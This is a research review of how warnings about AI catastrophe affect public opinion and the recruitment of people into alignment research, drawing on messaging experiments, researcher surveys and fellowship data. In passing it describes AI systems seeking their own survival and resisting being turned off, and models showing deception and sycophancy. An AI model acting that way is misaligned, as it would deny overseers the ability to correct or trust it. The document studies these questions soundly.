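Hope can also reduce motivation. For *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding had people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress in cutting global carbon emissions. Compared with the pessimistic account, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to cut emissions. It did not increase their sense of efficacy.

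Good news about progress and efficacy messages are both hopeful, but in the terms of Rogers's theory the first mostly lowers perceived threat and the second raises perceived efficacy. A student who hears "Researchers are getting much better at catching deceptive models" mainly learns that the danger is shrinking, and perhaps that other people are handling it. "Three students built this test last summer, and we need people to try it on larger models" tells the student that someone like them can help.

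A newer trial tested a message of the second kind. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages and exercises in 31,324 Americans, with a control group who watched a video about tying knots. One of the most successful described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, had helped advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act. It also told people that taking action would make them happier and help them form close connections.

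This message raised a combined measure of public advocacy by ten percentage points (*d* = 0.30). The measure covered signing up for newsletters, sharing a video and committing to marches and conversations. The message also raised political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by six points. In follow-up experiments, the efficacy and emotional parts each helped, but they worked better together.

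Another message in the trial combined frightening consequences with possible solutions, much as Witte recommends, and did less well. This doesn't refute Witte's model, because the two messages differed in many ways besides fear. The frightening one asked people to write about whether climate action would make the world fairer, not whether it would succeed. Many Americans were also already worried about the climate before the trial, and Witte advises against repeating the threat to people who are already frightened.

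Even the successful messages may not have had lasting effects. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later and detected no differences between the groups. But only about a quarter of the original participants replied, so the follow-up could easily have missed a modest effect.

Making a message more vivid or personal also has limited value if it doesn't make action seem more useful. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one good and one bad. Some read a factual report, others read letters from an imagined stranger living in 2050, and others read letters that appeared to come from their own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on whether they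 gave a 50-cent bonus to charity. The letters also made the good future seem less likely.

Telling people their own share of a problem may not motivate them either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Environmental agencies widely promote carbon footprint calculators, but telling people the size of their footprint did not motivate change. One person's footprint is a tiny part of global emissions, so people who see theirs may be reminded how little they can do alone, though the result has other possible explanations.

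Overall, the climate trials favour messages that link the audience's own action to a group that is getting results. But most of the effects are small, and the participants were members of the public deciding what to do in the next few minutes.

### Articles and headlines about AI

The AI experiment most relevant to fear and hope comes from a University of Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The frightening article described only the risks. The hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

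This is close to the comparison needed to test Witte's model, but the hopeful article made other people's efforts seem effective without telling readers that they could help.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

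Of the three articles, the frightening one most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people and the margin of error when comparing two groups would be about 0.16 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

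The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation partly by making regulation seem more effective. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, so fear and perceived efficacy both seemed to help, as Rogers's theory predicts. Support for a pause also rose with fear, but it fell with hope. A pause may appeal most to people who doubt that milder measures will work.

The results most relevant to recruitment are those on readers' intentions. People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more inclined than the control group to look for more information and to talk to someone about AI risk in the next six months. Readers who felt more fear or more hope also tended to have stronger intentions.

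This is the opposite of what we would expect if the frightening article had mostly produced fear control, which should have made its readers less inclined to read more about the subject. The average could still hide a minority who wanted to avoid it, particularly among people who thought nothing could be done.

Another weakness, which a commenter on the forum post pointed out, is that the study used only one article of each kind. Any difference in their effects could therefore come from something other than emotional tone, such as a better example or a clearer explanation. Using several frightening and several hopeful articles would have made it possible to separate the effect of tone from these other factors. Johanna also says that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses, that choosing the right statistical analysis was difficult, and that readers should treat the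 results with some caution.

Larger experiments have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems with AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

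The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. Their concern about present harms might have fallen if the warnings had made them want to stop thinking about AI altogether. However, reading a few headlines is much milder than reading Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, so the experiments may be weak evidence of how people respond to the bleakest arguments.

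### Talks and videos, before and after

Other studies have used more intense material but had no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, watched a video or read an article about the danger, and then answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

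The study also asked participants to list and rank possible causes of human extinction, and counted them as more aware of the risk if AI moved up their list or appeared on it for the first time. An average of 40% of participants met this criterion. The rest counted as unaffected, even if AI moved down their list, so the 40% figure doesn't show how many people became more dismissive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more recent survey, conducted at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book and the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a longer conversation that included objections to Soares's case, and the audience asked questions afterward.

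Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The effect was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it.

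Without a control group, we can't tell how much of this was due to the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an anonymous survey reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares also had a stake in the result, as both the speaker and a co-author.

The survey is even less informative about avoidance, because the people most likely to avoid the subject would not attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Another 40 people completed the first survey at the event but not the second. Some may have left because they found the subject unbearable, or they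 may have left for unrelated reasons.

Few of the 89 people who remained were potential recruits. Only 13 were students, and another 13 were retired. About a quarter worked in science outside universities, and some of them might have had relevant skills. But the survey had no questions about whether people wanted to work on the problem or thought such work could succeed. It shows that a frightening talk can make an interested audience more worried, but the theories at issue mainly concern what people do once they are worried.

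### Do warnings about extinction repel people?

Some campaigners think warnings about extinction are counterproductive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers people's psychological defences, so most of the public will probably dismiss it. They rely partly on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become defensive of their self-esteem and worldview. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and have trouble caring about dangers unlike any they have experienced.

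Their own evidence comes from a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four messages and chose the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst.

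This method can rank messages but can't show that any of them repels people. Because participants only compare messages with each other, one must rank last even if all of them motivate people. To test whether a message repels people, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that read no message. They also asked people to predict their own reactions, and people may not know what would move them to act.

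The experiments with control groups give little support to the stronger claim. The frightening article in the Oxford dissertation made people more worried about AI, more supportive of a pause and more inclined to learn about it. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe. Health warnings that mention death also have a positive effect on average. A minority may still respond defensively, but there is no sign that most people do. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to messages about AI.

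Their weaker claim is more plausible. Messages about jobs and children may well persuade more people to sign a petition than messages about extinction do, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also more worried about present harms. This matters to a campaign that needs millions of supporters, but less to a research field that needs a few thousand people with unusual skills.

An audience's average reaction to a talk can be a poor guide to how well the talk recruits. In a hypothetical example, a speaker gives two talks to similar audiences of 1,000 students. After a talk about jobs, 300 students sign a petition and one applies for an alignment course. After a talk about extinction, 100 sign, 50 complain that the speaker is ridiculous, and ten apply. A recruiter should prefer the talk about extinction, even though a campaigner should prefer the one about jobs.

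Trippenbach and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved many people already in AI safety to act. They suggest that these people are unusual in being able to think about death and remain effective, which would explain why the field keeps using such warnings. The warnings may also work on more people than they suppose. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to most students, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes rather than last.

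### From opinions to applications

These AI studies measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, which policies they supported, or what they planned to read and discuss, but none measured effects on careers. A student can become much more worried about AI, support a pause and tell a friend about it without considering alignment research. No published trial of AI warnings appears to have counted course enrolments or job applications.

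The climate experiments show why the missing outcome matters. In Goldwert and colleagues' control group, 65% of people were willing to commit to attending a climate march, but only 22% reported signing up for a climate group's newsletter, which takes a minute. Signing up is probably the closest measure in these trials to joining a reading group on AI safety, but it demands far less than a fellowship.

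The order of requests may also affect how many people act. Goldwert and colleagues asked people to take several actions, presented in random order, and fewer people took each action the later it appeared. A recruiter who ends a long event by asking people to follow an account, join a mailing list, donate and apply for a course may therefore lose applicants by putting the application last.

Efficacy messages can also strengthen people's intentions without changing their behaviour. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, reports that in an earlier experiment, *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, self-efficacy and response efficacy both led people to intend to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljic, 2025) examined behaviour as well as intentions. It tested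 messages meant to raise confidence in oneself, in the group or in the organisation running a campaign. The messages often made people intend to support the campaign, but changed what they did only in limited circumstances.

Stronger interventions may do better. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* reports increases in climate advocacy, activism and civic participation. It also gives an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism. At that rate, even the trial in 63 countries would have included about six such people. An experiment on the general public can therefore measure small changes in common behaviour precisely but miss what makes a few people devote years to a cause.

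A trial of recruitment would therefore need to approach people with relevant skills and count a rare outcome. In the earlier example, an efficacy message with a *d* of 0.2 raises the share of students who apply from 5% to 7.4%. The experimenters would need about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the message raised applications to 20%, as the most optimistic reading of the health experiments implies, about 75 in each group would be enough.

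A fellowship could run such a trial cheaply by varying the wording of its invitations. Its own mailing list would be a poor sample, because people who find the subject too frightening to think about are unlikely to have joined it. A computer science department could instead send the invitations to all its students, including those who would rather not hear about AI risk.

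## How AI researchers and students respond to the case for alignment work

Unlike most members of the public, many AI researchers and machine-learning students could take up alignment research if a warning convinced them. Some of them ignore the subject. Under Witte's model, they may be unworried, like Asha, or worried and hopeless, like Carla, and only the second group should be avoiding it out of fear. The evidence on how many AI researchers feel threatened is fairly good, but there is much less on whether they think alignment research would work. A good deal of the evidence suggests that researchers who ignore the subject are often more like Asha than Carla.

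### What AI researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers. Of the 3,718 who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%).

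The wording of the question partly explains why so few people mentioned extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might still write "misinformation", because it is already happening. The question identifies a person's biggest worry, but Witte's prediction depends on how threatened they feel, and they could feel very threatened by their second-biggest worry too.

Researchers seem much more worried when a survey asks about catastrophe directly. Severin Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that about 40% of respondents to a large survey of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey came from an organisation concerned with existential risk, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. It may also lead people to put a number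 on something they had never thought about. But asking people for a single worry hides every concern except the one they name.

The result also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together these come to 12.0%, which is still a small minority, and the true share is probably lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

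Many of the others may doubt that very powerful AI is coming. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Of those who did not think it inevitable, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. A researcher who thinks AGI is hype has little reason to feel susceptible to its dangers, so under Witte's model a warning would leave them unmoved.

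The survey closed in July 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then, so some respondents have probably become more worried. The response rate was only 7.6%, and people interested in AI's effects on society may have been more likely to reply.

### Experts' beliefs and a small reading test

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. About two-thirds were from academics, and 9% were from AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

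Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. People can think that someone in their profession should worry about a danger without being very worried themselves. In addition, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

Many respondents also knew little about the arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third knew as little about the alignment problem itself.

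People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already find the danger plausible may also be more likely to read about it. Nor does unfamiliarity rule out avoidance, because someone who has avoided the subject for years will know little about it.

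Field also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook
- an older warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid story about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
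- a news article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could easily have been chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. A higher dropout rate after Aschenbrenner's story than after the news article would suggest that some of the 24 people who quit may have been avoiding the subject, rather than just being busy.

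One reader who disliked the passage saw no evidence in it, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line. These comments would count as fear control by the standards of the focus group study of e-cigarette warnings described earlier. But scientists often object to such forecasts, even about things that don't frighten them.

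### Interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

A survey can't easily show why someone rejects an argument or declines to act on it. In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five had written papers submitted to at least one of two major machine-learning conferences.

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) describes interviews that centred on two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have reasons to stop people from turning them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument accepted it, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second.

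The most common objections were that the danger was small or that somebody would deal with it. Some interviewees thought developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, or that tests would catch any problems before release. Others said that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed goal, or that human oversight would prevent disaster. Seventeen considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought other global risks were more dangerous. People who hold these views are closer to Asha than to Carla.

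Gates also asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, three already did and 13 were potentially interested. Most of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities or skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or were not at the forefront of the relevant research.

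Hopelessness was not among the main reasons they gave. This is informative because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought AGI would never happen, so those who answered were more likely than the others to feel threatened, which fear control requires. However, Gates had not told them that alignment was nearly impossible, as MIRI's *The Problem* tells its readers. A researcher might also say "I have other priorities" to avoid thinking about something frightening, perhaps without realising it.

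Accepting the danger seemed to make little difference to whether people wanted to work on it. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the first argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. Gates suspected that many had treated the question about interest as a practical one, about whether they were free to add a project close to their existing research. Rogers's 1983 theory can explain this better than Witte's model because it includes what people give up by acting. Researchers give up much less by adding a small project in their own field than by starting again in a new one.

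Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. We would expect fewer replies if hearing the arguments had made many people avoid the subject. But there was no control group, and people may have wanted to please someone they had spent an hour talking to.

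None of the 12 who did something new had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. We should therefore be cautious about the experiments that measured only people's intentions.

### Which arguments researchers like

In a later pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical pieces, especially those by other machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was a series by Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems can change in surprising ways as they grow. They were less keen on essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that many people in the AI safety community admire.

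In their comments, the researchers often objected to philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fear. They wanted more empirical evidence. Their objections could be defensive, but machine-learning researchers are used to judging claims by experiments and might dislike a philosophical essay on any topic.

Readers of the study pointed out that a piece can be popular without being persuasive. Steinhardt's series says little about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with all of it and carry on as before. Gates's own talk, one of the materials rated, came joint second even though it discussed existential risk at length. It may have done well because it drew on the interviews and answered the objections researchers had raised. But people may also have rated it generously because they knew Gates was running the survey.

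These studies suggest that recruiters start by demonstrating the problem in a current system, then offer a project that uses the listener's existing skills. The demonstration gives unconvinced researchers a reason to take the threat seriously, and the project gives those already convinced something to do. Neither Field nor Gates and Burns tested whether this approach leads people to change careers.

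### More people want places

If grave warnings drove most potential recruits away, we might expect training programmes to have trouble filling their places. Instead, they turn most applicants down. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five rounds of the fellowship:

| Round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
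| Winter 2025 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications to the summer programme rose by 87% in two years. Some of the increase in 2026 may be due to a new central application process, which replaced separate reviews by each research group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years.

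Programme places have not kept pace with applications. MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. It had 98 fellows in summer 2025, equal to 6.7% of completed applications, and 120 places in summer 2026, equal to 5.4%. Other programmes have also expanded. SPAR, which is remote and part-time, accepted about 300 people in one recent round.

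Many of those who get in stay in the field. MATS says 75% of its participants from before 2026 now work on AI alignment, transparency or security. This is slightly below the 80% quoted earlier for participants from before 2025, perhaps because recent participants have had less time to find jobs.

Rising applications are evidence against the idea that warnings about AI repel most capable students, but the warnings may still repel some. People who avoid the subject never apply, so application figures don't include them. Suppose that 10,000 suitable students hear the case for alignment research one year and 10% apply. Three years later, 40,000 hear it and 6% apply. Applications rise from 1,000 to 2,400 even though a smaller share of students applies. Without knowing how many people heard the case, we can't tell whether those who hear it have become more or less likely to apply.

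Applicants may also have reasons unrelated to the danger of AI. MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 worth of computing. Its mentors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a fellowship can lead to a well-paid job. The field is also larger and more respectable than it was in 2022. A student might apply for any of these reasons without ever having feared AI, or might accept the danger and apply despite being afraid.

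Programmes could learn more by asking applicants why they applied and how they rate the four beliefs in Witte's model. If they asked after deciding whom to accept, nobody would feel pressure to give the right answer. Universities would need to ask students who heard about the programmes but did not apply why they didn't, and how they rate the same beliefs. Someone would also need to follow successful applicants after they join to find out whether they become distressed.

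### Can I contribute?

Strong competition may make people doubt that they could do alignment research, even if they think it is worthwhile. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS, 600 reached the last stage and 120 got offers, according to MATS (2026). Even if all the applicants had been excellent, about 2,080 would have missed out. Rejected applicants can easily conclude that they are not good enough for this work, when the evidence shows only that there were not enough places.

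The selection process is also imprecise. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated participants. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. The test may be more useful than this suggests, because mentors only rated people who had been accepted, most of whom had probably done well on it. Even so, one rejection is weak evidence that someone could not do the work.

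MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. At least one research group wanted 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who came close the first time, or who have since improved, are probably more likely to reapply, so the difference doesn't mean that reapplying would more than double a rejected student's chances, though the student might find it encouraging.

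Most rejected applicants may not return. The four previous rounds drew 4,812 completed applications, but only 569 people in summer 2026 said they had applied before, or about 12 for every 100 earlier applications. Some people had applied more than once, and others had been accepted or had found work elsewhere, so we can't call everyone who didn't return discouraged. Surveying rejected applicants who didn't reapply would be one of the easier ways to look for learned helplessness, because they have tried and failed.

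A student might also rule themselves out before applying because they believe only exceptional people can contribute. Some of Gates's interviewees gave a milder version of this reason, saying they were not at the forefront of the relevant research. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS tries to counter this belief by saying that ambitious people from many backgrounds can "meaningfully contribute". In Witte's terms this is an efficacy message, but it may not convince a reader who knows the acceptance rate. It might help more to describe useful work that people can do without a fellowship, such as reproducing a published experiment.

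Recent progress in AI has given students another reason to doubt that they can contribute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A student who expects to need two years of training might reasonably wonder whether any work will be left for them.

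But the same result could encourage Carla, who doubts that the research can succeed but doesn't doubt her own ability. Evidence that AI agents can speed up the research might raise her response efficacy. Someone who doubts only their own ability may now be even less sure that they are needed. Whether the news attracts or discourages recruits overall therefore depends partly on which doubt is more common.

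How the agents' work affects self-efficacy may also depend on how recruiters describe it. The agents worked on problems that people had already identified and could measure. A newcomer might still help find new failures, work out how to measure them or check whether an apparent solution still works in larger models. If agents learn to do those tasks too, the claim that students are needed may stop being true, and doubting it will be sensible rather than a sign of low confidence.

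It is too early to see any effect in the MATS figures. Applications for summer 2026 closed in January, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gave a June deadline, both before the result came out. The winter 2027 round is the first that could show an effect, although a fall in applications could have many other causes.

### Distrust of the messenger

People may also reject the case for alignment because they don't trust those who make it. In Transformer, Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares academics' past suspicion of the community worried about existential risk to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics considered the community "very fringe".

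Some of the distrust is understandable. Many AI safety researchers share funders, offices and friends, and often publish on their own forums instead of submitting their work to outside reviewers. Leaders of AI companies warn that their products could be catastrophic while arguing that they should be the ones to build them. A student who hears such a warning may suspect that it is partly advertising, and could wrongly dismiss the danger because of that suspicion rather than fear.

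Witte counts it as a sign of fear control when people dismiss a warning as manipulation, so distrust can be hard to tell apart from fear control. But if fear is the cause, suspicion should rise as the warning gets more frightening and fall when it comes with a believable way to help. If distrust is the cause, who is speaking should matter more.

A commenter on Gates and Burns's study suggested testing this by giving researchers the same essays under different authors' names. An experimenter could also include a promising research project in half of the essays. If readers dismissed an essay under Yudkowsky's name but accepted it under a respected machine-learning professor's, recruiters would do better to choose a different speaker than to soften the warning.

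## Surveys and first-hand accounts from people already in AI safety

People who work in AI safety have already heard the warning and acted on it, but staying in the field can mean working for years on a frightening and possibly unsolvable problem. Surveys and personal accounts suggest that many people find this hard. They mention exhaustion, guilt and self-doubt more often than hopelessness, though nearly all of this evidence leaves out the people who gave up.

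### A survey of people in high-stakes work

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on large global problems and discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez, 2026, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*). Rodriguez, the host, put the sample at about 80 people, while Greenberg said that about 60 to 110 answered, depending on the question. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

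| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (one's own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent reported six difficulties. About half (52%) said these had at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

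Greenberg's published percentages combine AI safety workers with people who work on animal welfare and other causes, though they are often quoted as if they described AI safety workers alone. Someone who campaigns against factory farming may feel guilty or burnt out for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The sample is also small, so the 45% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. And people who are struggling may be more willing than others to answer a survey about psychological difficulties.

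Greenberg didn't test whether hopelessness drives people out of the field, though two of the figures together might suggest that it does. He asked whether people had thought of leaving because of their difficulties in general, and he combined hopelessness and depression in one item because the two often occur together. A researcher who had despaired of solving alignment and one who was depressed after a divorce would therefore have ticked the same box.

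Hopelessness can't explain all the thoughts of leaving. If the same people answered both questions, and all of the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression had considered cutting back or leaving, another 16% of the sample would have considered it without reporting either. That is more than a third of the 45%. It is also possible that the two groups don't overlap at all. Greenberg could narrow this down by comparing the share who had considered leaving among people who felt hopeless and among those who did not.

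Imposter syndrome, which resembles low self-efficacy, was about twice as common as hopelessness about the problem, which is low response efficacy. If AI safety workers are like the rest of the sample, more of them doubt themselves than doubt the work, and a manager might keep more of them by giving honest feedback than by arguing that alignment is solvable. But people who were sure the work was useless may have left before Greenberg could ask them.

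The most common complaint, difficulty switching off, is nearly the opposite of avoidance. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that some clients live in a constant low-grade state of emergency and compulsively check the news. Greenberg compares these clients to a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend keeps checking the weather before each trip and flies only when conditions are perfect, and so never learns that flying is safe without the checking.

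Reading every post about a new AI model does not make the reader safer either. The reader is responding to fear without reducing the danger, which is how Witte describes fear control. Yet a survey that measured avoidance would record this person as unusually engaged.

### Insecure work or a frightening subject?

Greenberg's survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these rates are unusual. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter used an AI model to find similar figures for early-career academics.

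| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of about 7,600 postdocs surveyed by *Nature* had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students in a meta-analysis had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
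| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic |

The commenter suggested that AI safety has reproduced a familiar high-pressure workplace, with long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in the field may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering.

Another commenter replied that academics are poorly paid and have little job security, with too many PhDs competing for too few posts, whereas AI safety is better funded. The commenter argued that if people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the subject itself must be adding to their distress. The first commenter answered that many people in AI safety face the same pressures, because permanent jobs are scarce and they often move between fellowships and grants that last only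 months.

The figures aren't enough to settle this, partly because they measure different things. The postdocs had thought about leaving, while Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought about doing less. The figure for depression among PhD students comes from studies that looked for clinical symptoms, whereas Greenberg's respondents chose a word from a list. Greenberg also checked for clinical disorders and found that very few respondents seemed to have one. On that measure, they may have been healthier than the PhD students.

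Even identical rates could have different causes. A better test would compare people within AI safety. If insecure work is the main cause, researchers on three-month grants should be more distressed than those with permanent jobs, whatever they think of the risk. If the subject is the main cause, then among people with equally secure jobs, those who think the risk is higher should be more distressed. The cause matters because someone who quits over a run of short contracts is responding to what Rogers called the costs of acting, and a more hopeful message about alignment would not bring them back.

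A third commenter pointed out that believing the stakes are enormous may both make people anxious and lead them to change careers and work hard. If an organisation calmed its staff by persuading them that the danger was small, they might work less.

### High estimates of risk among the field's leaders

The people who run the field think the danger is grave. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine put the probability at 70% or more.

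Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10%. The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, and a commenter objected that the sample drew heavily on one school of thought. So the median doesn't represent expert opinion in general, but it shows that people can believe the threat is very high and keep working on it.

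This would contradict Witte's model only if the same people also thought their work was useless, and the survey did not measure that. Their estimates already include whatever good they expect the field to do.

Suppose two leaders both put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. One thinks it would be 95% if nobody worked on the problem, and the other thinks it would be 71%. They would give the same answer to the survey, but the first thinks the work lowers the risk by 25 percentage points and the second by only one. The median respondent's estimate of 25% is also far from despair, since it means they think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe.

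Respondents could also name up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Some may have passed over research because they doubt it will work, and others because they think it already gets a larger share of the money. Because many attendees do other kinds of work, their persistence is weak evidence about what keeps alignment researchers in the field.

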